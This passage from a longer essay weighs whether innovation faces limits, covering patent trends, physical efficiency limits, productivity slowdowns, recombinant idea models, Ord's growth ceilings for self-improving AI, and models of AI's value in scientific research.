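Huebner's forecast for events is hard to test because it requires a new edition of the chronicle, compiled by the same rules, and historians need time to see which recent developments mattered. His second indicator, the number of patents issued to US residents divided by the US population, is easier to check. He found that it peaked in 1916 and took the overall decline since then as further evidence of a limit. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports that this rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its 1915 level by 1999. Smart used other tables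 from the same patent office and put the rate at 95% of its 1914 peak, according to a passage from his review that a reader quoted in the web discussion *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005).

The recovery continued, and in 2019 the patent office granted about 167,000 patents for inventions of US origin, or roughly 510 per million people. No ten-year average on Huebner's graph is above 400, so his bell curve for patents was wrong. This doesn't show that Americans had become more inventive than in Edison's day, because patent law changed a lot over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute notes. Both the earlier decline and the recovery are therefore weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling.

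Huebner also suggested that his data might reflect a limit in the human brain, which now receives far more information than it can process. In that case, inventions such as information filters, artificial intelligence and improvements to the brain could revive innovation. Better thinking would then be the scarcest input to innovation, whereas it would have little left to find if the economic possibilities were running out. Inventions per head would fall in either case, so the decline doesn't show which explanation is right.

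### Distance from the physical limits

In Adler's article, Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas behind nanotechnology, proposed tracking particular capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. This is better than counting events. For some capabilities, we can also calculate the best that physics allows.

A solar cell made from a single material can turn at most about a third of sunlight into electricity. Light with too little energy passes through, and light with too much loses the surplus as heat. For silicon the limit is about 29.4%, and by 2025 the best laboratory cells had reached about 27.8%. Under concentrated sunlight, cells that stack several materials, each suited to a different part of the spectrum, have reached a record of about 47.6%, compared with a theoretical limit of about 87%.

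Lighting has even less room for improvement. By the definition of the lumen, no lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt, and only pure green light can reach that limit. The limit for white light that people would want in their homes is roughly 350, depending on how faithfully it has to show colours. An old filament bulb gives about 15 lumens per watt, and the best LED lamps on sale give about 200.

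Computing, by contrast, is still far from its physical limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, announced in 2024, use about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers. If such an operation involves erasing a thousand bits, which is a rough guess, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the chip uses more than 150,000 times as much. Silicon chips will probably not get near that minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023.

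| Technology | Best so far | Limit | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar cells | 27.8% | 29.4% | 1.06 times |
| Solar cells of any design | 47.6% | 87% | 1.8 times |
| White LED lamps | 200 lumens per watt | about 350 | 1.75 times |
| Conventional silicon chips | processors of 2023 | Ho and colleagues' estimate | 200 times |
| Any computer that erases bits | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 150,000 times |

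If efficiency doubled every two years, silicon would reach its limit in about 15 years, and a successor could keep up the same pace for another 20. Even the limit in the last row isn't quite final, since a computer can in principle avoid erasing bits by running its operations reversibly.

The size of the gap between a technology's performance and its physical limit does not show how much progress is left. Solar cells are only about twice as efficient as they were in the mid-1970s, but the price of solar modules has fallen by more than 99%, mostly because manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. Few of those manufacturing improvements would appear in a chronicle of great inventions, which supports Smart against Huebner. Airliners, by contrast, fly at about 900 km/h, more than a million times slower than light, yet they are hardly any faster than they were around 1960. Concorde flew at twice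 the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and airlines then retired it without replacing it. Air travel reached the kind of economic limit Huebner had in mind, far below the physical one.

### The growth record

The economist Robert Gordon uses the speed of travel as one example of a much broader slowdown. The usual evidence for this slowdown is total factor productivity. *Productivity Trends in Advanced Countries between 1890 and 2012* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2016) covers thirteen countries and finds one big wave of productivity growth, which reached the United States between the world wars, and western Europe and Japan after the Second World War. A smaller wave, associated with computers, reached the United States in the mid-1990s.

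In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon gives these average rates for American total factor productivity:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

Gordon infers that the century after 1870 was exceptional. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern chemistry and the telephone changed almost every part of daily life, and many of those changes, such as freeing families from carrying water, can happen only once. He thinks computers also brought large gains, but in a narrower range of activities, mainly entertainment, communication and information. The energy historian Vaclav Smil takes a similar view, according to a review in American Affairs. He sees the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as a one-time boost from the discovery of how physics, chemistry and biology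 work, and slower innovation as a return to normal.

A falling growth rate doesn't by itself imply a ceiling, because equal yearly gains also shrink as a percentage of a growing total. But the American slowdown is steeper than equal yearly gains would produce. Between the middle of the 1920–1970 period and the middle of the 1970–2014 period, productivity rose by about 85%, while its average growth rate fell by two thirds, from 1.89% to 0.64%. The absolute gain per year therefore fell by almost 40%. Either progress got harder or people put less effort into it, and research effort per unit of progress is evidence about which happened.

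But the figures don't fit a fixed ceiling very well either. On the logistic curve introduced earlier, the growth rate is k(1 − A/K), so it falls linearly as productivity A approaches the ceiling K. Suppose the unhindered rate, k, was 1.89%. Growth of 0.57% in 1970–1994 would then put the economy at 70% of its ceiling, growth of 1.03% in the following decade would put it at 46%, and growth of 0.40% after that would put it at 79%. Since productivity didn't fall in the 1990s, the ceiling must have risen by roughly 70%. Decade averages also reflect booms and slumps, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but if there was a ceiling, computers appear to have raised it.

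Gordon also forecast that American output per person would grow by about 0.8% a year between 2015 and 2040. From 2015 to 2024 it grew by roughly 1.7% a year. The average could still fall by 2040, but so far the slowdown has been milder than he predicted.

In *Scientific stagnation*, the writer Gwern Branwen draws a more cautious conclusion. He defines stagnation as a decline in marginal returns, meaning that an additional dollar or trained scientist produces less new technology or well-being than before, averaged over the whole economy. During stagnation, particular technologies can still improve exponentially, total output can still rise, and inventions as important as the internet can still appear. For example, world population rose from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6 billion in 2000. If the number of scientists had merely kept pace with population and each had become half as productive,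 they would still have produced more than 1.8 times as much in total, so total output alone would not reveal the stagnation.

Branwen infers that people should trust smooth forecasts less and give more weight to long periods of almost no progress, such as astronomy between the first century BC and the Renaissance. He also expects technologies to advance unevenly, a few quickly and the rest slowly. He makes an exception for AI because the returns he describes come from human minds, which are much the same as they were 1,500 years ago. A different kind of mind might start on its own curve of returns.

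Progress that depends on a growing number of researchers is also vulnerable, because that number may stop growing. A paper from the Center for Global Development forecasts fewer workers and fewer potential innovators, and therefore slower growth in living standards, though the frontier would still move slowly outward. In the idea production function, if research effort stops growing and φ is below 1, the growth rate of knowledge drifts towards zero, although knowledge itself keeps increasing. To people living through it, this would seem much like a soft ceiling, but the cause would be a shortage of research effort rather than of things to invent, so more or better thinkers would fix it.

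### New instruments and successive S-curves

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern and a longstanding opponent of Gordon's pessimism, thinks the image of low-hanging fruit leaves out the ladders that people can build once they have picked the low fruit. In science, the ladders are instruments supplied by technology. Alessandro Volta described the first electric battery in 1800, and seven years later Humphry Davy used batteries to isolate potassium and sodium, which no chemist, however clever, had managed before. Telescopes, microscopes and X-ray machines also opened up new fields, and Mokyr expects fast computers and gene sequencing to do the same.

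Mokyr's argument is a better answer to the fishing-out argument than to Huebner. Each new instrument makes new discoveries possible, so the supply of easy discoveries doesn't just run down. But instruments cost money. Davy's batteries fitted in a basement, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost about ten billion dollars. If instruments in general became that expensive, discovery would reach an economic limit even though new fields kept opening. In some fields, though, costs have fallen. Sequencing one human genome cost around a hundred million dollars in 2001 and less than a thousand twenty years later. So Mokyr's argument is strong in fields where instruments are getting cheaper, such as biology, and weaker in particle physics.

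A related reply is that progress can continue even as individual technologies level off. Most technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they mature. If a new technology takes over each time an old one flattens, the sequence can look like a single unbroken rise. For example, if each technology levels off at ten times the performance of the last and arrives twenty years after it, a graph of the best available performance over a century looks like steady growth of about 12% a year. Kurzweil describes the history of computing as such a sequence, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. An engineer in 1950 who correctly estimated how much vacuum tubes could still improve, and took that as the limit for computing, would have badly underestimated later progress.

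The reply depends on there being another curve to move to. Lighting went through candles, gas, filaments and fluorescent tubes before LEDs, each better than the last, but no sixth technology can double the efficiency of a good LED lamp. Airliners could in principle go much faster, but no affordable successor has arrived. The examples are also somewhat selected, since people draw successive S-curves for technologies that had successors. These curves do show that a plateau in one technology is poor evidence that no other could serve the same purpose better. Whether a successor exists has to be judged separately for each purpose, and physical limits settle the question only where existing technology is already close to them.

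### Ord's ceilings and the speed limit

Ord's August 2026 paper considers the same problem for AI systems that help build their successors, and asks how a period of explosive growth would end. (Whether AI can speed up its own improvement is a separate empirical question.) Ord generalises the logistic equation to dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where A is again the AI's capability, f describes the growth and g is a drag that starts near zero and eventually catches up with f. Growth stops when the two are equal. The drag might arise because there is less left to improve as a system approaches the best possible design. It might also come from the difficulty of managing an ever larger and more complicated system, in which case growth could stop well short of the best design.

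The drag is hard to detect early, as it is on the plain logistic curve, where a system at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate.

Ord also describes a limit on how fast AI can improve, separate from any limit on the level it can reach. AI improves in rounds, and he calls the length of a round the generation time. Rewriting the software around an AI model might take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The shortest rounds change only a small part of what makes AI better, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Ord therefore thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero.

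Suppose each round doubles capability and takes half as long as the one before, starting with 24 months. The rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into 48 months. If no round can take less than three months, the system completes nine doublings in 60 months and is 512 times as capable as at the start. If the minimum is one month, it completes eighteen, for a gain of about 260,000 times. The minimum therefore greatly affects how capable the system is at a given date. But if a ceiling stops everything at 512 times, both systems reach the same level, the faster one after about 50 months and the slower one after 60.

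Together, the two kinds of limit produce a sequence of phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth settles into a faster exponential if each round still improves the system by the same proportion, or into a straight line if each round adds only a fixed amount. Finally, capability levels off as the system nears its ceiling. Predictions of an explosion and of a plateau could therefore both turn out to be right, a few years apart.

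How high the plateau lies depends on which ceiling the process meets first, and the ones Ord lists differ a good deal in firmness.

| Ceiling | What could raise it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | nothing | hard |
| Resources of one solar system | other stars, reached slowly | hard at home, soft beyond |
| Silicon chips | another kind of hardware | soft |
| Neural networks | another kind of algorithm | soft |
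| Training data | new observations and experiments | mostly soft |
| Flaws in the AI that starts the process | a different starting point | soft |

The hard limits on technology are mostly far away. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose a game that gives its opponent too great an advantage, and couldn't forecast chaotic systems far ahead, but nothing suggests that present technology is close to what such a reasoner could build. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, humanity would need all of that power in about 1,300 years. Further growth would require other stars, and the number within reach grows at best with the cube of time. Energy use could then keep growing, but each doubling would take longer than the last, which makes this limit a soft one.

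The limit on speed is partly hard, because signals can't travel faster than light, but for most kinds of research the limit comes from engineering, and better engineering can relax it. Huebner's economic limit is soft because it depends on costs. A canal across America isn't worth digging today, but it would be if digging were much cheaper, so his 85% is a share of a total that can grow.

Better thinking can't move a hard limit, so even a very clever designer can do little to make LED lamps more efficient. At a soft ceiling, the value of intelligence depends on whether a way past exists and how hard it is to find. Physics leaves room for computing to improve by a factor of more than 100,000, but silicon leaves room for perhaps 200, so finding a successor to silicon would be extremely valuable. In air travel, engineers have known how to fly faster than sound since the 1940s, and the difficulty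 has been getting passengers to pay for it.

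## The case that more knowledge makes intelligence worth more

### More to combine

Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, better metalworking and a wine press. Machlup's acceleration school thought that invention in general worked this way, and *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) builds an economic model on the idea. Weitzman compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get new ones, which it can then cross too.

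In the simplest version of this argument, a new idea combines two old ones. A set of n ideas forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs, 100 give 4,950 and 1,000 give 499,500. Each tenfold increase in ideas gives researchers roughly a hundred times as many pairs to try.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* follows the process through several rounds, assuming that 1% of pairs work. A hundred ideas yield 49 new ones, the resulting 149 yield 61 more, and for a while growth looks fairly ordinary. But after five rounds researchers have about 1.6 million untried pairs to test, and one round later they have 153 million. If each test costs a million dollars, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests. From then on, progress depends on how many combinations people can afford to test, and having more to choose from makes no difference. Weitzman concluded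 that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn an abundance of possible ones into usable form.

That makes sifting the scarce input, but it doesn't by itself make sifting more valuable over time. Someone who tests pairs at random finds one useful idea per hundred tests whether 5,000 pairs remain or 500,000. More knowledge gives her more pairs to test but doesn't make her more productive. The 1% is also only an assumption. Doubling the number of ideas quadruples the number of pairs, so if each doubling also cuts the useful share to a quarter of what it was, the number of useful pairs stays at about fifty, and invention stops once people have found them.

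### The best recipe so far

In that example, ideas either work or don't. But working ideas also differ in quality. Candles still worked when people replaced them with light bulbs, which were better. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones therefore gives each combination, or "recipe", a quality drawn at random, and assumes that people use only the best recipe they have found.

Suppose first that researchers try recipes one at a time, and that quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that very good recipes are very rare. After K trials, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1/(K + 1), because each of the K + 1 recipes is equally likely to be the best. With this distribution, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one was. The next trial therefore adds 1/(K + 1) on average, and the expected quality of the best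 recipe after K trials is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58.

This sum has no upper limit. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) uses the same series to argue that an AI's improvements to itself could keep shrinking and still add up without bound. But the sum grows extremely slowly. Raising the best recipe by one more unit always takes about 1.7 times as many new trials as have already been run.

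Combinations make up for this. Jones's recipes can each include or omit any of the N known ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. One more ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and since ln 2K = ln K + ln 2, it adds about 0.69 to the quality of the best one, whether it is the tenth ingredient or the thousandth. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, productivity eventually does too, even though a shrinking share of untried recipes improves on the best. In Jones's full model, researchers add ingredients according to the idea production function described earlier, so with φ below 1, lasting growth still requires more and more researchers.

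The result depends on how common extremely good recipes are. Jones calculates it for several distributions of recipe quality. The middle column below shows what his method gives when the number of ingredients rises from 100 to 400.

| Distribution of quality | Best recipe, 400 ingredients compared with 100 | Growth if ingredients increase 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (quality has a maximum) | almost the same | stops |
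| Gompertz (very thin tail) | 1.3 times | falls towards zero |
| Normal | 2 times | 1% a year |
| Exponential | 4 times | 2% a year |
| Lognormal (thicker tail) | over 100,000 times | ever faster |

The first row is a hard limit and the second is much like a soft ceiling, so recombination doesn't rule out either, however many recipes there are.

Nobody can observe the quality of recipes that nobody has tried, so Jones looks for indirect evidence. How often researchers set records depends only on how fast they try recipes, not on how the recipes' quality is distributed. If the total number of trials grows exponentially, the yearly number of records stays constant. If the total doubles with each new ingredient, the yearly number of records rises. Jones finds that American patents increased in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, and that academic publications have increased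 five- to ninefold since 1970. He also cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades.

These figures fit the combinatorial model better than the alternative, in which records arrive at a constant rate. But patent counts also depend on patent law, and academics have career reasons to publish more. Even perfect counts would only show that people are trying recipes faster. The distribution of recipe quality would still have to be inferred from the steadiness of past economic growth, which is weak evidence about recipes far better than today's.

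### What it costs to search

Jones also assumes that researchers can evaluate every recipe. Thirty ingredients make about a billion recipes, and 266 make about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. If each evaluation had a fixed cost, a research budget growing by 4% a year would make K grow by 4% a year in the long run. The best recipe would then improve by about 0.04 every year, which is a shrinking percentage. Whether growth stays exponential or fades therefore depends entirely on how much it costs to reject bad recipes.

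The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations of ideas are useless, like chicken ice cream. Jones replies that people can dismiss such combinations at once, and that only good ideas take time to evaluate. Chess grandmasters, for instance, often find the same move that a computer chooses after searching billions of positions. The mathematician Henri Poincaré likewise thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind.

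This reply fits awkwardly with another of Jones's assumptions, that each recipe's quality is independent of the others. If that were true, a cook would learn nothing about other recipes by trying one, and so could never learn to keep meat out of desserts. People can reject recipes quickly because similar recipes tend to turn out similarly. But this also means a million variations on a bad idea offer far fewer chances of success than a million unrelated ideas. Jones leaves such correlations to future work, though he expects the result to hold if they are weak.

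An earlier model gives less reason for optimism. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) ask how AI that predicts which combinations are promising would affect growth. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, researchers in the model get worse at searching as the number of combinations increases, so progress slows but never stops. AI can postpone the slowdown, but Agrawal, McHale and Oettl think any machine will eventually face too many combinations to search efficiently.

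Jones's exponential distribution can also show how much good judgement is worth as knowledge grows. Suppose a laboratory can run 45 tests. One researcher chooses pairs of ideas at random, while another can always recognise the best pair.

| Ideas | Pairs | Best of 45 random tests | Best pair of all | Gain from perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
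| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4.4 | 13.7 | 9.3 |

With ten ideas, judgement adds nothing, because the laboratory can test them all. As the number of ideas grows, the random tester does no better but the perfect judge's results keep improving, so the ability premium rises with the stock of knowledge. This is the strongest form of the argument from recombination, but it requires judgement that can pick out the best ideas however many there are. Someone who can only rule out the worst 90% gains 2.3 over the random tester with either 100 or 1,000 ideas.

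### Choosing what to test

Real judges are imperfect, and tests cost money. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) model this situation in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, using Weitzman's search rule. A predictive model, which might be an AI or a scientist's intuition, gives each candidate a probability of success. The laboratory tests the candidates in order, from most to least likely to succeed. It stops when one succeeds, or when the next candidate's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of the test.

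For example, suppose there are ten candidate drugs and a success is worth $100 million. Conventional methods give them chances of 10%, 9%, 8% and so on down to 1%. An AI gives three of them chances of 30%, 15% and 6%, gives four others 1% each, and rules out the other three. The better predictions show more clearly which drugs are worth testing, but they don't improve the drugs, so both sets of chances add up to 55%.

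| Cost of a test | Most tests worth running (conventional / AI) | Chance of finding a drug (conventional / AI) | Expected gain from using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 10 / 7 | 43% / 46% | $6m |
| $5m | 6 / 3 | 37% / 44% | $19m |
| $10m | 1 / 2 | 10% / 41% | $24m |
| $20m | 0 / 1 | 0% / 30% | $10m |
| $35m | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% | $0 |

When tests are cheap, the laboratory can test nearly every candidate, so the AI's main benefit is saving a few tests. The AI is most valuable when tests cost about $10 million, because bad choices are expensive but the best candidates are still worth testing. At $35 million, even the candidate the AI ranks highest isn't worth testing, so the AI's predictions are worth nothing. Better prediction can increase the number of tests, as in the $10 million row, or reduce it, as in the two rows above it.

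If each trial lasted five years, testing the AI's three candidates one at a time could take fifteen years. The laboratory could run the trials at the same time, but then it couldn't save money by stopping after a success. The third candidate would matter only if the first two failed and it succeeded, and the chance of that is about 3.6%. That chance is worth $3.6 million, but the trial costs $5 million, so the laboratory would drop the third candidate. Agrawal and colleagues expect laboratories either to run slow tests in parallel or to run fast tests in sequence. Better predictions and faster testing each make the other more worthwhile. Their main example is the self-driving laboratory, where a robot tests the AI's suggestions and the results improve its next ones. They also warn that science could stay stuck with slow testing if nobody pays for the change.

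A model trained on previous tests is most reliable for candidates similar to those already tested, but the best candidates may not be similar to them. A laboratory may therefore want to test some less promising candidates just to improve the model.

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) expect AI to help more in fields with plenty of data, such as biology, than in parts of physics where surprising observations are rare. They treat scientific productivity as the product of four terms, for choosing questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. Because the terms multiply, a loss at one stage reduces the benefit of gains at another. If AI makes a team ten times as productive at design, but the extra designs halve its productivity at testing, the team's output rises fivefold.

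### A larger economy to use the results

Someone has to discover a technique only once, no matter how many people use it. A technique that cuts costs by 1% across an economy saves $100 billion a year in a $10 trillion economy and $1 trillion a year in a $100 trillion economy. A researcher in the larger economy could therefore take ten times as long to find it and still produce as much value per year of work.

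The value of a year's research is therefore roughly the percentage by which it improves productivity times the size of the economy. This value rises as long as the economy grows faster than research productivity falls. If research productivity falls by 3% a year while the economy grows by 4%, the value of a researcher's work rises by about 1% a year, even though she discovers less each year.

The idea production function shows where that growth has to come from. One more researcher raises A by δ·A^φ, which is δ·A^(φ−1) as a proportion of A. If output equals A times the population L, as it roughly does in Jones's recipes model, the value of her work is

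δ·A^(φ−1) · A·L = δ·A^φ·L.

With a fixed population, accumulating knowledge makes research more valuable only if φ is above 0. At Jones's earlier estimate of −2 for the United States, doubling A cuts the value of a researcher's work to a quarter, unless the population that uses the results also quadruples.

This can happen in a growing population. If φ is −2 and both the population and the number of researchers grow by 3% a year, the formula for steady growth given earlier implies that knowledge grows by 1% a year and output by 4%. Research productivity falls by 3% a year, so the value of a researcher's work rises by 1%, as fast as wages. The growing market offsets the increasing difficulty of research enough for this value to keep pace with wages, and this holds for any φ below 1 if research keeps a constant share of the population. But if the population and the number of researchers stop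 growing, a researcher's work is worth a quarter as much in money, and an eighth as much relative to wages, by the time knowledge has doubled.

Markets can also expand without more births. Charles Jones and Paul Romer, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, list the growing extent of the market first among their basic facts about growth, and name globalisation and urbanisation as causes. But this source of growth is limited, because a technique that everyone already uses can gain new customers only through population growth or higher incomes.

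A larger economy also tends to make more kinds of things. A 1% saving in making hearing aids is worth 1% of the hearing-aid industry, not 1% of the economy. If the number of industries grows as fast as the economy, the market for a typical improvement doesn't grow. The argument from scale therefore works best for techniques that most industries can use, such as a cheaper way to generate electricity.

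### Noah Smith's three gains

Noah Smith expects large gains from AI even if it never becomes much cleverer than people. In Noahpinion, in 2026, he gave three reasons.

First, people can copy machines. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but a society can build more data centres whenever it chooses to invest in them. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. Robots would extend the advantage to physical work. Because a data centre can control them remotely, even an ant-sized robot could draw on as much computing power as a large one.

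Copying also becomes a greater advantage as knowledge accumulates. Each physicist has to be educated separately, which takes longer as the burden of knowledge grows, while an AI can be trained once and copied a thousand times. But adding copies lowers the marginal return to thinking, just as each extra pilot adds less to an air force short of planes. Copies with the same information will also tend to suggest the same ideas, an extreme case of the duplication that worried Machlup. Giving them different data and problems helps, as long as there are enough separate problems worth solving.

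Smith's second reason concerns practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because each employee knows a different set of tricks and isn't always aware of using them. Chinese companies have accumulated similar knowledge over four decades of refining rare earths, so competitors can't simply copy them. Smith suggests that competitors could record their own workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and let an AI combine the recordings and propose small improvements.

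This could help weaker companies catch up, although each can catch up only once. It is less clear that it would speed up the leaders. A recording shows what a worker did but not which of her movements mattered. To find that out, a company has to change one thing at a time on a working production line, and Smith accepts that many of these experiments would fail. A trial that ruins a batch of mirrors may cost far more than the thinking behind it, in which case the speed of testing limits progress, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model. Smith also notes that if companies can learn each other's methods more easily, they may have less reason to develop new ones.

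The third reason is the most speculative. Linguists and computer scientists spent decades looking for simple rules that describe how people communicate, with little success. Language models then learned to write like people, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith uses the term "cloud laws" for patterns that are reliable enough to use but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. He thinks they might also exist in economics, plasma physics and turbulence. A group of scientists can't easily find such a pattern, because each of them has to understand part of it and explain that part to the others, but a machine can use the whole pattern without dividing it up. If there are many cloud laws, knowledge in the form of recorded data becomes much more valuable to minds that can find them, and people with ordinary tools are not near the limit that Chollet describes.

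Protein folding seems to be another example besides language, since AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without giving biologists a simple rule for folding. But both cases had features that made success more likely. Children learn to speak from a few years of listening, so language must contain patterns that a brain can pick up, and people have written down trillions of words. Natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, and AlphaFold's developers could train it on about 170,000 known structures. We have no such reason to expect success with economies or turbulent fluids. The details of turbulence may be chaotic. Economists have at most a few hundred well-recorded recessions to learn from, and any pattern in them may disappear once investors and governments act on it.

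## The case that other inputs set the limit

In the arguments so far, the value of intelligence rises or falls as knowledge grows. Another view is that its value depends instead on the experiments, machines, data and permissions that go with it. An extra hour of thinking can then add a lot in one field and almost nothing in another, and a new instrument can quickly change how much it adds.

### Amodei's five limiting factors

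Amodei, who explained marginal returns with the example of an air force that has too few planes, lists five things that could be scarce when intelligence is plentiful.

| Factor | Example | What could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the one before | quicker experimental methods |
| Need for data | particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them | a bigger accelerator |
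| Intrinsic complexity | nobody can predict three bodies orbiting one another far ahead | very little |
| Constraints from humans | rules on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | reform and persuasion |
| Physical laws | nobody can unstir a pudding | nothing |

Most of these factors limit what intelligence can achieve more over one year than over thirty. A clever enough biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, and a clever enough physicist might find a way to build the accelerator faster. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less over time as intelligence makes it possible to work around more of them.

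His main example is biology, a field he has worked in. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. The same few people often make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. And successful projects often started small, so lack of money wasn't the main obstacle.

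This evidence is suggestive, but the same few people also tend to have good laboratories and able students. And during those 25 years, biologists had to sequence enough bacteria and viruses before they could find out what the CRISPR system was for.

Even if Amodei is right about the tools, their effect on biology depends on how they combine with everything else. Suppose tools account for half of the field's progress and begin to arrive ten times as fast, while the other half continues as before. If the two halves add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If each advance instead needs a new tool and then ordinary work that takes as long as the tool used to take, biology moves only 1.8 times as fast. Much of the disagreement about AI and research is about which of these calculations is closer to the truth.

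### Vinding's two models of growth

The philosopher Magnus Vinding traces the disagreement to two meanings of "intelligence". One is what an individual mind can do, and the other is the ability to achieve goals in general. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes a lot of the first kind, but it also takes rockets, fuel, machine tools and thousands of suppliers.

In Vinding's Model 1, individual brainpower is by far the main driver of growth and its main bottleneck. Once machines surpass people in enough mental abilities, that bottleneck disappears, and the economy might double every few months or weeks. In Model 2, people are one part of a large network of tools, and each generation's tools largely determine what the next generation can build. Brainpower is then one bottleneck among many, so growth continues roughly on its present course even after machines outthink everyone. Vinding presents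 the models as two ends of a spectrum and finds the second much more plausible.

One of his reasons is that human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, while tools and institutions have changed enormously. But the number of brains grew along with the tools, so we can't tell from history which mattered more. An input can also set the limit even if its quality never changes.

He also observes that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3% in the 2010s. A defender of Model 1 can reply that growth will take off only when machines have the right set of abilities, perhaps including planning and programming. Vinding doubts this because, even with better plans and programs, growth would still have to wait for factories and power stations. A model with explicit bottlenecks helps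 show when each side would be right.

### Research as a chain of tasks

Benjamin Jones provides such a model in the 2025 paper that quantified Amodei's marginal return. He divides research into tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. Machines do some of them and people do the rest. (Machines here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.) The research input R in the idea production function then becomes an average of r, the amount of work done on each task:

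R = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The exponent θ determines what kind of average this is. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one becomes a thousand times as productive.

| θ | Kind of average | R afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 500.5 |
| 0 | geometric | 32 |
| −1 | harmonic | 2.0 |
| −∞ | the weakest task alone | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so neglected tasks hold back the whole field. How much AI speeds up the field then depends on θ, the share of tasks that machines perform, and how productive the machines are at those tasks.

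A laboratory in the model divides a fixed budget so that progress is as fast as possible. Suppose it spends a third of the budget on machines, and all the machines become 1% more productive. It can now get the same work out of them for about 1% less, which frees a third of 1% of its budget. Progress is proportional to the budget, so spending the savings across all the tasks raises the rate of progress by a third of 1%. The percentage gain from machines that are 1% better (the elasticity) therefore equals the machines' share of research spending. Spending the savings differently would add almost nothing, because the laboratory had already divided its budget in the best way.

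Jones gets his figure of one third for machines from American and OECD statistics, in which labour makes up about two thirds of research spending. He warns that much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials, many of which AI can't replace.

### What infinitely good machines would add

At θ = −1, the arithmetic resembles that of a project whose steps follow one another, so their times add up. Suppose a project takes 36 weeks, with 12 spent on machine tasks and 24 on human tasks. At θ = −1, the best division of the budget gives each task the same share of money as of time, so machines also account for a third of the spending.

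If the machines become infinitely good, their 12 weeks vanish and 24 remain. The laboratory can also spend the third of its budget that paid for them on hiring 50% more people, which shortens the human tasks to 16 weeks. The project then goes 36/16 = 2.25 times as fast.

For a finite improvement, write S for the machines' original share of spending and m for the factor by which their productivity rises. The laboratory takes part of the benefit as faster machine work and part as lower spending on machines, and each changes by a factor of √m. The rate of progress rises by a factor of

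1 / (1 − S + S/√m)².

| Machine productivity (m) | Rate of progress | Machines' share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2% |
| infinite | 2.25 | 0% |

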